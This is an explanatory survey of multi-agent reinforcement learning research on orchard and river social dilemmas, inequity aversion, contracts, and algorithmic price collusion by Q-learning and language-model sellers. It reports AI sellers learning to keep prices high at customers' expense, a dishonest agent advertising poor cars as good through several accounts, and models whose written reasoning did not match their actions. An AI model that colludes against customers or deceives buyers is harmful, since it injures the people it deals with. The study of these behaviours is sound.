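- Efficiency is the group's total reward per step, $\sum_i R^i / T$.
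- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, without the factor $N/(N-1)$ that Zheng and colleagues used in their tax study.
- Sustainability is the average step at which agents collect their rewards.
- Peace is the average number of agents in play, excluding those that a beam has removed.

Suppose three agents collect 10, 20 and 60 apples. The pairwise differences add up to 10 + 40 + 50 = 100. The Gini formula counts each pair twice and divides by twice the number of agents times the total harvest, so equality is $1 - 200/(2 \times 3 \times 90)$, or about 0.63. If one agent takes everything, equality is $1/N$ instead of 0. For sustainability, a steady harvest over 1,000 steps scores about 500, while one that ends at step 400 scores about 200.

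For about the first 900 episodes, the agents were poor at picking apples and the orchard stayed healthy. They found no use for the beam, which here removes an agent for 25 steps with a single hit, and mostly stopped firing it. Then they became so good at picking that they emptied the orchard about halfway through each episode. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

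After about 1,500 episodes, the harvest began to recover. Agents learned to use the beam to remove a rival and take its share when apples were scarce, and they gradually began doing this when apples were more plentiful too. Peace fell while efficiency and sustainability rose, until the harvest slightly exceeded its original level. The apples had time to grow back because fewer agents were picking at any moment. When the researchers disabled the beam, the final policies were much less sustainable.

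The agents thus preserved the orchard without learning to hold back for the common good. The fighting was itself a social dilemma, because late in training an agent earned more by using the beam, whatever the others did, but the group would have earned most if seven agents did not use it.

The recovery also depends on the learning algorithm. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the collapse and recovery with DQN. With PPO, the agents emptied the orchard and never recovered, even when the researchers adjusted the settings or extended training. They suggest this is because PPO learns only from recent experience, which is almost all greedy behaviour once the collapse has begun.

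### Private territory

Perolat and colleagues next let only one of the 12 agents use the beam. It learned to keep the others out of one part of the map, where it harvested sustainably and earned more than they did. The others generally exhausted the larger area left to them. An agent that controls a territory has a reason to leave apples on the trees, because it will be the one to pick them later.

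When every agent had a beam, walls determined how easily an agent could claim a territory. Regions with a single entrance led to more inequality than regions with several entrances or no walls. On one such map, the first agent to learn to keep others out had only a temporary advantage. On another, where one region had denser apples that regrew faster, the other agents never caught up. The game had no built-in property rules, although its designers provided the beam and walls that made territory defensible.

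### Cleanup and the dislike of inequality

Cleanup requires some agents to do the unpaid work of cleaning a river, whereas Harvest requires agents to refrain from taking apples. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) tested five agents on Cleanup and began each episode with too much waste in the river for any apples to grow. An agent that leaves the orchard to clean lets the others eat the apples. Ordinary selfish learners did badly in both games.

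Hughes and colleagues changed what the agents wanted. They subtracted a penalty from agent $i$'s ordinary reward $r_i$ whenever it was behind or ahead of the others:

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_j - e_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_i - e_j, 0).$$

Here $e_i$ is a running total of agent $i$'s rewards in which older rewards count for less. The researchers compare the first penalty to envy and the second to guilt. The strongest results came with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$. With these values, an envy-prone agent 4 points behind everyone else loses 20 points at that step, and a guilt-prone agent 4 points ahead loses 0.2.

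In Cleanup, two agents in groups of five guilt-prone agents regularly cleaned the river, and the total reward was high. Cleaning is the quickest way for an agent to reduce its guilt, because it produces apples for others. Envy did not help, because it can lead agents to fine those that don't clean, but a fine does not make cleaning itself more attractive.

In Harvest, envy helped much more than guilt, which helped only slightly. One envious agent among five could keep the orchard productive by fining agents that picked too much. Each fine took 50 points from the target and 1 from the agent imposing it, so the group lost the value of 51 apples, and the agents' total reward fared much worse than the orchard.

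The penalty's timing mattered as well as its size. When the researchers delayed it, the benefit disappeared. They conclude that the penalty acts as an early warning, because it punishes an agent for selfish behaviour long before the apples run out.

The dislike of inequality was built into the reward, but the agents learned to respond by cleaning or fining. The method requires agents to observe each other's rewards. Guilt works only if most of the group has it, because selfish agents can easily exploit those that have it.

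### Learning what the group punishes

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, gave agents a public record of who punished whom, and in what situation, instead of a view of other agents' rewards. Each agent trained a classifier on this record to predict whether the group would punish a given behaviour. The agent then received a bonus for punishing behaviour that the classifier predicted the group would punish, and a penalty for punishing any other behaviour.

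In one of the two games, 16 agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster as it covers more of the field, so the group does best by agreeing on one. Half the agents get double reward from red berries and half from green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and may turn grey when it eats, which makes it easy to spot agents that eat without planting.

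Across 20 training runs, the most common colour covered more than half the field on average, and the agents earned more than ordinary learners. They did not punish each other noticeably more, so the gain must have come from a change in what they punished. Total reward also rose in 10 runs of the other game, a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, where the agents had to agree on which to clean. The gain was smaller when each agent learned only from punishments it had seen itself.

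The agents learned what the norm was, but the designers built in the incentive to punish what the majority punishes. This incentive amplifies whatever pattern appears early in training, even a bad one. Some groups settled on blue berries, although every agent preferred either red or green.

### Gifts and binding contracts

Agents can also reward each other for cooperating. In gifting, which Lupu and Precup introduced in 2020, an agent can give part of its own reward to another agent. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) applies this to the Stag Hunt, where a gift can offset some of the risk of hunting the stag alone and encourage a partner to try it. Gifts are less useful against greed. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that gives away a point only loses that point, so a selfish agent has no reason to give.

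In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), agents learn to reward others in order to increase their own return. They do this by estimating how a reward will change the recipient's behaviour and how that change will affect the giver's return. But *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) points out that these rewards are not deducted from the giver's own reward, so the design gives agents extra reward to hand out.

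Agents bound by a contract don't need to trust each other. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent proposes a rule for transferring reward, which takes effect only if all the others accept. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, for example, a contract could require a defector to give 2 points to a cooperator.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
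| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns one point more than not cooperating, whatever the other player does. Both players should accept the contract, because each expects 3 points with it and 1 without it.

Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if agents can observe the whole state and have a wide enough choice of contracts, every equilibrium of one standard kind gives the group its highest possible total reward. The proof assumes that only one agent proposes contracts. That agent can keep the entire gain, since the others will accept any contract that leaves them no worse off than they would be without it.

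The researchers tested contracts with two, four and eight agents, using five training runs for each condition. In Harvest, an agent that took an apple from a sparse area gave points to the others. In Cleanup, the others gave an agent up to 0.2 points for each piece of waste it removed. Agents that negotiated from the start did poorly in Cleanup with four or eight agents. The researchers got better results by first training agents under random contracts, so that the agents learned what each contract was worth before choosing.

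With this training, contracts led to higher total reward than gifts or purely selfish training in both games, except when Harvest had two agents. Those agents did best with no contract because they had so much space that they barely affected each other. In most of the more complex games, contracts also did at least as well as a single program controlling all the agents.

The agents learned how much to offer, whether to accept and how to act under a contract. The designers chose what a contract could pay for, and the simulation enforced contracts, so no agent could break one. In the Trading Game, by contrast, partners had to protect themselves against cheating.

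### Self-interested learners in 2025 and 2026

Newer agents can still settle on an outcome that is worse for everyone. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), pairs of learning language-model agents played a repeated Stag Hunt, and 90 per cent of the baseline runs ended with both hunting hare. An agent that used opponent shaping, choosing its actions partly for their effect on what its partner learns, could lead the pair to the better outcome, in which both hunt stag. In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues had already used shaping to get cooperation that resists exploitation in several social dilemmas.

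*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent case of cooperation learned from selfish rewards. Its agents played 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma per episode and could remember the earlier rounds. Each agent played half its episodes against another learner and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy, without being told which kind of opponent it faced. The learners came to cooperate with each other, including those trained with A2C, the algorithm that failed to produce trade in Fruit Market.

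Weis and colleagues trace this cooperation to mutual extortion. Playing against many strategies teaches an agent to work out its opponent's strategy and adapt within the episode. An opponent can exploit this by making the agent cooperate more while giving less in return. New agents trained against a frozen adaptive agent learned to do this. When two of these extorting agents played each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Learners ended up defecting when they trained without fixed-strategy opponents or knew whom they were facing. These results held across 10 random seeds, but only in a game with two players and two actions.

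Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, extended reciprocity to a small two-player version of Cleanup. Their agent sees only its own rewards. It predicts how its partner will respond to an action, estimates what the result would be worth if it were in the partner's place, and adds this estimate to its own expected return. It also learns a hostile policy by subtracting this estimate instead, and switches to that policy when the partner stops cooperating. One such agent could get ordinary learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have defected. The cooperation is still partly built in, because the agent's objective includes its partner's estimated return, even though the environment's rewards remain individual.

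*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) also studies inequity-averse agents, but they use their own experience to predict what others earn. The best of these agents achieved a higher total reward than ordinary PPO in all three games tested. In Cleanup, they also did better than agents that could see the true rewards, and the worst-off agent earned more than twice as much. Private rewards are therefore less of an obstacle to inequity aversion than the 2018 design suggested, but agents still need a built-in dislike of inequality.

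Caftory and colleagues prevented the collapse in Harvest by replacing the reward. Their program ranks whole episodes by a measure such as efficiency, and a neural network learns to assign individual actions rewards that agree with the ranking. In one version, the network learned, without being given the rule, to reward eating an apple less when there were no others around it. Ranking episodes by efficiency alone let equality decline in another version, but ranking them by efficiency multiplied by equality kept both high. The agents learned how to preserve the orchard, but the designers chose that goal. The evidence is five runs in one game.

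Patience may help agents preserve a resource without any change to the reward. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) derives mathematical conditions under which self-interested learners come to cooperate if they value the future enough. In Gathering and Wolfpack, however, more patient agents defected more. The two results are compatible because patience favours whichever behaviour brings more reward later, which was removing a rival in Gathering but is leaving some apples on the trees in an orchard with an owner.

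## Do learning sellers compete on price or keep prices high?

Restraint among agents harvesting an orchard benefits everyone in the game, but when two sellers avoid undercutting each other, their customers pay more. Economists call this collusion if the sellers keep prices high by punishing anyone who cuts them. Competition law mainly targets explicit agreements, so it might not reach programs that learned to collude by trial and error. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) found that simple learning sellers learn to charge well above the competitive price. Later studies have reproduced the high prices but disagree about what sustains them.

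### Two sellers and a collusion index

Two sellers offer similar products that each cost 1 to make. In every period they set their prices at the same time, earn their profits and see what the other charged. If the prices are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the first seller's sales are

$$q_1 = \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}.$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy from neither seller. A seller that charges a little more than its rival loses some, but not all, of its customers.

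When both sellers charge about 1.47, neither can earn more by changing only its own price. In this competitive outcome, each earns a profit of 0.223 per period. Their joint profit is highest at the monopoly price of about 1.92, where each earns 0.337. But if one then cuts its price to 1.66, it earns 0.41 and the other earns 0.20. The sellers therefore face a social dilemma, though customers are better off when the sellers fail to cooperate, because prices are lower.

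The collusion index measures how far average profit $\bar\pi$ has moved from the competitive profit $\pi^N$ towards the monopoly profit $\pi^M$:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}.$$

If each seller earns 0.32 on average, the index is $(0.32 - 0.223)/(0.337 - 0.223)$, or about 0.85. Some studies use prices in this formula instead of profits, which gives lower numbers for the same behaviour. For example, two sellers that both charge 1.70 score 0.71 by profit but 0.50 by price.

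### The forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning sellers that chose from 15 prices and remembered the last pair of prices. Each seller's table had 3,375 entries, one for each price it could choose after each possible pair, and the seller updated only one entry at a time. The sellers chose at random at first and experimented less over time. Each experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions, and a session normally ended once neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

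The index averaged 0.85 in the main experiment and ranged from 0.70 to 0.90 across 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation. It was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

High prices can also result from a failure to learn, if the sellers never discover that undercutting pays. To test for this, the researchers waited until learning had finished, then forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. The rival cut its own price in the next period, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54, and both sellers usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. The first seller would have gained if its rival had not responded, but it lost money in more than 95 per cent of cases, typically 3 to 4 per cent of its discounted profits.

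The researchers also removed the conditions that make punishment possible. Sellers with no memory of past prices cannot respond to a cut, and they priced almost competitively. Sellers that gave little weight to the future, with a discount factor of 0.35 instead of 0.95, had an index of only 0.16. Much of that may arise because the 15 prices available to sellers do not include the exact competitive price. These results are evidence against a general failure to learn, since the same algorithm found roughly competitive prices when no other outcome made sense. The second comparison is harder to interpret because changing the discount factor also changes how fast the algorithm learns.

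### Punishment or a habit of returning?

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, October 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers. It again found high prices, and a forced one-period price cut lost money in 92 per cent of pairs. When one seller was instead forced to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival cut its own price in 960 pairs, much as it did after the forced cut.

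Both groups of researchers found that about nine in ten pairs of sellers eventually return to their usual prices from any of the 225 possible pairs of prices, but they interpret this in opposite ways. Calvano and colleagues interpret it as sellers having learned to restart cooperation after it breaks down. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reply that such a pair would return to its old prices after any disturbance, so one cannot tell from the return whether the rival is punishing a price cut. Another of their results supports this view: 77 per cent of their sellers, when matched with a scripted rival that would cooperate until the first price cut and then punish it forever, undercut that rival within four periods.

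A rule that punishes every departure from the agreed price, upward or downward, could still deter cheating, so the response to a price rise does not show whether the sellers learned to deter it. The profit calculation is stronger evidence against that claim. It held the rival's strategy fixed and found the seller's most profitable plan against it, which could include repeated price cuts timed around the rival's reactions. On average this plan earned 17.5 per cent more than the seller's learned behaviour. The gain was still 10.4 per cent in five pairs trained until their strategies had settled, as in the original study. So although the rival's reaction makes a single cut unprofitable, a seller that planned further ahead could profit from cheating.

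On this account, prices stay high because the sellers stop experimenting before they find the better plan. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives this idea some theoretical support. It derives conditions under which Q-learning sellers settle permanently on high prices after they stop experimenting, and a lower bound on the probability that they do.

The high prices also depend on the two sellers having trained together. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained sellers new partners, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso switched learning off before changing partners, and their price-based index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. A firm could not train such a seller in private and expect it to collude immediately with an unfamiliar one, although it might learn to do so faster than an untrained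 seller would.

### How long would it take?

With typical settings, the sellers in the 2020 study needed 850,000 periods to settle, which would take 97 years if they changed prices once an hour. In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026) conclude that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to a firm's objective. They also object that the competitors all use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, which in a real market would suggest an explicit agreement. They add that a firm would not want this algorithm, because the first alternative pricing rule does better.

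Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, noting that profits begin to rise long before learning is complete and that more advanced algorithms might learn faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested the second point with soft actor-critic, a method that uses neural networks and adjusts its estimates for many similar prices at once. Learning took about 50,000 periods, or six years of hourly price changes.

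The faster sellers colluded less reliably. Their index averaged only about 0.30 over 100 runs, and 36 per cent of forced price cuts were unprofitable. The profitable cuts usually gained very little, often hundredths of a per cent. Frick also reports that sellers using PPO, the algorithm used in hide-and-seek, reached an index above 0.80 in about 5,000 periods. Those sellers charged high prices whatever their rival did, so they did not punish price cuts and a competitor could easily have exploited them.

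A study of German petrol stations, cited by Frick, provides some indirect evidence from real markets. Average margins rose by almost a third over a couple of years after two nearby competitors both adopted pricing algorithms, but barely changed when only one did. Learned collusion would produce this pattern, but the study observed prices and margins, not the programs' strategies. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) finds no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices, and cites work in which enough experimentation removes the collusion altogether.

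### When sellers move at different times

Real sellers rarely change their prices at the same time. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, had Q-learning sellers take turns setting prices and found that they could still learn to collude when they had few prices to choose from. With more prices to choose from, their prices increasingly moved in cycles that stayed above the competitive level.

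*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) studied two sellers that updated their prices at random times instead of taking turns, and varied how often their updates coincided. The outcome depended on what a seller knew about its rival.

| What the seller knows when setting a price | Updates always coincide | Updates never coincide |
|---|---|---|
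| Nothing about earlier prices | High prices if it experiments little | Close to competitive |
| Rival's average price since its own last update | High prices and punishment | Little above sellers acting at random |
| Rival's current price | High prices and punishment | High prices and punishment |

Sellers with no memory can only reach high prices by raising them together. When both charge low prices, both lower their estimates of a low price's value, and they switch to a high price at about the same time. If only one can update, it raises its price alone, loses customers and returns to a low price. Sellers that can see the current price don't need to switch together, because each can respond to the other's latest move.

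This bears on rules meant to help customers compare prices. Western Australia has required petrol stations to change their prices simultaneously once a day since 2001, and Conjeaud and colleagues cite research linking the rule to higher prices. Germany publishes petrol prices without requiring simultaneous changes, which increased competition there. The simulation offers one reason for the difference, although the two markets also differ in other ways.

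Murthy and Pandey (2026), in *Failure Modes of Deep Multi-Agent RL in Asynchronous Pricing*, ran a similar test with sellers that used neural networks and could charge any price within a range. Their index is based on prices, and they estimate that one based on profits would be 0.15 to 0.20 higher. In the table, delay is the age of a seller's information about its rival's price. One unit of time is the average gap between a staggered seller's updates.

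| Timing | Delay | Index (mean ± standard deviation, five runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | None | 0.69 ± 0.11 |
| Staggered | None | 0.36 ± 0.08 |
| Staggered | 0.5 | 0.32 ± 0.09 |
| Staggered | 1 | 0.28 ± 0.09 |
| Staggered | 2 | 0.30 ± 0.10 |

Staggering the updates cut the index by almost half, and adding a delay lowered it a little further. The simultaneous sellers also had more practice, because they updated twice as often as the staggered ones. But when staggered sellers updated as often on average as simultaneous ones, with no delay, the index still reached only 0.40.

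Murthy and Pandey call the simultaneous result tacit cartel formation, but they did not force any price cuts, so the sellers may have kept prices high without any way to deter undercutting. Learning also failed outright in two of five runs with five updates per unit of time and a delay of one, where prices spiralled above the monopoly level. An index calculated from those runs would wrongly indicate extreme collusion.

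The results of the two studies differ for sellers that see their rival's current price. Staggered timing hardly affected these sellers in the first study, which used Q-learning with 15 prices, but it halved the index in the second, which used neural networks with a continuous price range. The algorithm or the choice of prices could explain the difference. Staggered timing hindered collusion in both studies, but neither gives a reliable estimate of how much it would do so in an actual market.

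### Sellers built on language models

A Q-learning seller has to learn that a lower price attracts customers, whereas a language model has already been trained on text about price wars and cartels. The language models that set policy in Harvest could also draw on prior knowledge. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) examined whether language-model sellers punish cheating and what they learn from further reinforcement learning.

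This test improves on the original forced price cut by copying a running market, including its random numbers, and forcing a cut in only one copy. Any later difference between the copies comes from the cut, apart from small irregularities in how the models run. The test also compares the rival's response with that of a seller that maximizes only its current-period profit, because such a seller would partly follow a price cut, but not as punishment.

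Tran and Yu mainly studied Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. Before training, it charged far more than the monopoly price, earned less than a competitive seller and ignored its rival. They trained separate copies against three kinds of opponent: a copy of the model, a tit-for-tat player that matched the model's last price, and a cheater. The cheater undercut the monopoly price by 10 to 25 per cent in about half of all periods, unless a costly price war deterred it. Each trained model then played against a copy of itself.

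| Trained against | Price against its own copy | Copy's response to a 10% cut |
|---|---|---|
| Itself | Close to competitive | None |
| Tit-for-tat | Twice the cost, slightly above monopoly | None, so the cut pays |
| A cheater | Twice the cost in the main run | Matches the cut, which then loses money in 4 of 9 runs |

The models trained against tit-for-tat learned not to undercut, because that opponent copied every price cut. It never cut its price first, so they did not learn how to respond to a cut. The models trained against the cheater learned to match its prices, which also happened to keep prices high when they played against copies of themselves. Profits in the two cases were almost identical, at 1.50 and 1.49 times the competitive level, so the collusion index could not have shown the difference between them.

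Even the protection against undercutting was weak. Price cuts of up to 5 per cent were still profitable, and in two of the nine runs the copies undercut each other into a price war. No language model learned by itself to punish undercutting with a price war, although this would have been profitable and would have deterred it. The models hardly ever tried this response, so training had almost nothing to strengthen. Q-learning sellers, which try every price, learned it in 49 of 50 runs, but with about 30 times as much experience.

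Tran and Yu also tested traders, who receive private information about an asset's value and then place orders. Large orders move the price against the trader, so traders in a cartel would order less than competing traders. One pair of trained language models earned as much as such a cartel, but each model was ordering the number printed in its instructions, and it did the same when trading alone. Q-learning traders also ordered less than competing traders would, without punishing each other. They had stopped trying some profitable large orders because random price movements had made those orders look unprofitable.

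Models that had instructions but no further training also rarely punished rivals. Of nine such sellers, only GPT-5.2 did, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. Several others wrote about price wars or retaliation in their reasoning but did not retaliate. A model's knowledge of cartels is therefore poor evidence that it will form one, and its written reasoning does not reliably predict what it will do.

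### When undercutting ruins the sellers

Language models had the opposite problem in another simulated market. In *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026), five firms sell one product for 365 days. Each unit costs the firm 1, and the firm also pays a daily overhead of 2 and a 5 per cent tax on its cash. Each customer looks at a few firms chosen at random and buys from the cheapest. A firm that runs out of cash leaves the market for good.

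When customers compared three firms, 87 per cent of firms run by Gemini 3 Flash and 67 per cent of those run by GPT 5.4 went bankrupt after undercutting their rivals until they were selling below cost. The surviving firms then raised their prices to more than three times the cost, so customers benefited only temporarily. Firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 all survived, at prices just under twice the cost. There were only three runs per condition, but the differences between models were large.

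The crashes were worse when customers compared more firms. When customers compared all five, more than 65 per cent of the firms went bankrupt whichever model ran them, even if every firm had instructions never to sell below cost. This is partly because the cheapest firm gets all the sales when every customer sees every price. Under the paper's accounting formula, a firm that starts with 500 in cash and sells nothing goes bankrupt in about 50 days, even if it never charged too little.

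Karten and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to act as a stabilising firm that holds its price when others cut theirs. During training, firms' survival rate rose from 21 to 87 per cent, and the price settled near twice the cost. Survival among competitors without stabilising instructions also rose, from zero to 68 per cent. The training gradually reduced the number of firms with these instructions, which made later markets harder to keep steady.

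The stability was a goal of the training and did not emerge from competition. The paper's overall score rewards survival, steady prices, profit and resistance to fraud, but has no term for what customers pay, so a well-run cartel could score well. A firm that refuses to match its rivals' price cuts is useful when they are selling at a loss, but at higher prices the refusal would only protect all the sellers' margins.

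Buyers' behaviour can also lead sellers to compete on something other than price. In a second market in *Agent Bazaar*, one dishonest seller ran several accounts and advertised poor used cars as good ones. When it controlled nine of the twelve accounts, it took 10 to 17 per cent of revenue. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a 2025 study from Microsoft Research, language models acted for both customers and businesses. Customers strongly favoured the first proposal they received, and response speed was worth 10 to 30 times as much to a business as quality. A business facing such customers has more to gain from answering first than from charging less.

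### Why similar agents end up with different prices

The experiments with Qwen3-0.6B provide the cleanest evidence because only the training opponent changed. The most profitable strategy was to charge a fixed price close to the competitive one when the model trained against a copy that never systematically cheated or retaliated, and to keep prices high when the opponent matched every price cut. The prices a seller learns to charge therefore depend on how the other sellers in the market behaved during its training.

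The markets also differ in whether sellers can recover from a price war. Calvano and colleagues' sellers could not go bankrupt, and their lowest price was 1.43, well above the cost of 1. They could fight a price war, recover and try again for hundreds of thousands of periods. When the researchers allowed prices down to just below cost, the index fell but stayed above 0.60. In *Agent Bazaar*, a firm that loses a price war goes bankrupt and leaves the market. Before the extra training, its model had no earlier markets to learn from and was given only a short history of its own results.

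The markets also differ in how many customers a small price cut attracts. In the two-seller market, a cut wins some of the rival's customers, while in *Agent Bazaar* it wins every customer who sees both prices. The firms studied by Brusatin and colleagues also charged high prices or undercut each other depending on how many firms customers compared, and Fruit Market's farmers seemed to compete for buyers in a similar way. But the number of customers at stake cannot fully explain the difference, because Q-learning sellers with identical products still had an index above 0.77. With only two sellers and endless repetition, they could learn high prices even when a small cut would take the whole market.

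The behavior of language-model sellers also depends on which model is used. In *Agent Bazaar*, three models ran firms with the same customers and costs. One kept all its firms in business, while the other two bankrupted most of theirs. Karten and colleagues cite another simulation, Vending-Bench Arena, in which competing frontier models formed price cartels. Neither result alone justifies calling language models collusive or destructive sellers.

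## How well do the results hold across training runs?

Calvano and colleagues could run their pricing experiment 1,000 times because a table of 3,375 numbers takes little computation to train. Neural networks take far more. Hide-and-seek agents needed 34 hours to reach ramp defence, and pairs in the Trading Game needed up to four days to trade reliably. Most of the best-known claims about tool use, trade and taxation therefore rest on ten training runs or fewer.

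| Claim | Independent training runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek goes through six stages | 3 | Six stages, with each run plotted beside the average |
| Fruit Market prices follow scarcity | A separate population for each of 14 tree densities | Prices moved in the expected direction |
| Some farmers become merchants | Separate populations with a quarter and a tenth of the usual trees | Four merchants among eight agents, then six among eight |
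| Trading Game agents swap food in two pairs | 5 | Two pairs in 4 runs, tolerated theft in 1 |
| They swap about one for one even if one food is scarcer | 10, in two groups of 5 | Averages from 3 runs in each group |
| Learned taxes match the Saez formula in the one-decision economy | 5 | No significant difference in welfare |
| Learned taxes beat the formula on the map with four quarters | 10 for each tax system | Significantly higher average welfare |
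| Learned taxes beat the formula on the divided map | 5 for each tax system | Significantly higher average welfare |

### Sixteen agents in one population

The 16 agents in a Fruit Market population have separate networks but learn from each other's behaviour, so they don't count as 16 repetitions of the experiment. If the Banana Farmers never learn to make offers, no Apple Farmer can sell anything, and all 16 agents fail together. The merchants likewise needed a price difference that other agents had already created.

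The loss of information depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the results of two agents in the same population. If each result has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $n$ results has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1 + (n-1)\rho\big],$$

so the population provides as much information as $n / [1 + (n-1)\rho]$ independent agents. For 16 agents, that is 6.4 if $\rho$ is 0.1, 1.9 if it is 0.5, and 1 if it is 1. When the question is whether a population trades at all, $\rho$ must be close to 1, because trade needs both sides.

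Testing finished agents repeatedly describes those agents more precisely, but it doesn't show what another training run would produce. When Garbus and Pollack kept agents' usual partners away from the fire, they collected 80 data points for each distribution of exchanges, but these came from ten evaluations of two pairings in each of four runs. Zheng and colleagues describe the four-worker economy using 16,000 yearly incomes for each tax system, but these came from ten runs.

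Training a separate population in each of several settings gives better evidence than one run, but weaker evidence than a full repetition. Johanson and colleagues started with untrained networks at every density of trees, so each population had to learn to trade from scratch. Suppose three populations have fewer apple trees than normal and three have more, and chance alone decides whether the price of apples rises or falls in each. All six prices would move in the predicted direction one time in 64. A consistent trend is therefore good evidence that scarcity affects price.

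The evidence about any one setting is much weaker. When only one population was trained in a setting, an odd result could come from the setting or from the random seed. For example, trade almost disappeared in four of the 14 conditions when offers had to match exactly. Trade may be impossible to sustain in those conditions, or some of the four populations may have had unlucky seeds. Training several populations at each density would separate the two explanations.

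### What a row of successes can establish

Suppose a behaviour appears in every one of $n$ independent runs. If its true success rate is $p$, the probability of that happening is $p^n$. The one-sided 95 per cent lower bound is the rate at which an unbroken row of successes would have only a 5 per cent chance:

$$p^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Runs, all successful | Lower bound on the success rate |
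|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

Even if all three hide-and-seek runs count as successes, the results are compatible with a design that reaches the last stage in only 37 per cent of runs. This figure is a cautious lower limit, and the best guess after three successes out of three would be much higher.

The calculation also requires a definition of success, preferably one that the researchers chose before seeing the results. At least one pair of agents swapped food in all five of the Trading Game's ordinary runs, which gives a lower bound of 55 per cent. If success means that all four agents form two trading pairs, only four runs qualify. The bound then solves

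$$5p^4(1-p) + p^5 = 0.05,$$

which gives 34 per cent.

The AI Economist's results need a different test because they are differences between averages, not successes or failures of individual runs. Zheng and colleagues compared the learned planner with three other tax systems in six versions of Gather-Trade-Build, using two definitions of welfare. The planner did better in 35 of these 36 comparisons at the 5 per cent significance level. If the tax systems were equally good, chance would produce about two significant differences, in either direction. The comparisons are not fully independent, because some share training runs, but chance is still unlikely to explain the planner's lead within this simulation.

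In the one-decision economy, the test found no significant difference between the planner and the Saez formula, but with five runs it could easily have missed a modest one. The close agreement between the two tax schedules is better evidence that the planner found the known answer.

### Standard error, spread and averages

Error bars can show either the standard deviation, which measures how much individual runs vary, or the standard error, which measures how precisely the researchers know the average. The standard error equals the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of runs, so with ten runs its bars are less than a third as long. Zheng and colleagues used standard errors in their main comparisons, while Garbus and Pollack used standard deviations.

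Suppose average welfare over ten runs is 1,120 under one tax system and 1,000 under another, with a standard deviation of 100 in both. The standard error of each average is about 32. The difference of 120 is about 2.7 times its own standard error, so it would be statistically significant in an ordinary test. But if results follow a normal distribution, a single run under the better system would have higher welfare than a single run under the other only about 80 per cent of the time. With 1,000 runs, the standard errors would shrink to about 3, but that percentage would stay the same. Someone choosing a tax system for one economy would want to know both the standard errors and the percentage.

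An average across runs is not much use when the runs end in distinct outcomes. In the Trading Game, one run ended in tolerated theft and four in paired exchange, so their average would describe a group that never appeared. Garbus and Pollack analysed the run with theft separately because they found its behaviour so interesting. Outcomes were mixed again when they made one food scarcer than the other, with tolerated theft emerging in one of five runs in the first set and two of five in the second.

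Five runs of each arrangement are too few to show that the second doubles the risk of theft. If the true rate were 30 per cent in both groups, two sets of five runs would give different counts 73 per cent of the time. Including the five ordinary runs, theft appeared in four of 15. If all 15 runs share one underlying rate, its 95 per cent confidence interval is 8 to 55 per cent.

Garbus and Pollack calculated exchange rates from three theft-free runs in each group, leaving out a fourth theft-free run in the first group. They excluded runs with theft because gifts to a third agent distort the rate. This is sensible, but it means the surprising one-for-one rate applies only to agents that settle into paired exchange.

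An average can also hide large differences between agents in one population. When the middle region of Fruit Market had a tenth of its usual trees, three Apple Farmers earned between 692 and 1,090 points per episode. The fourth failed to learn the trade the others relied on. It barely bought any apples and earned 182 points. The average for the role must be between 664 and 764, at least three and a half times what the fourth agent earned.

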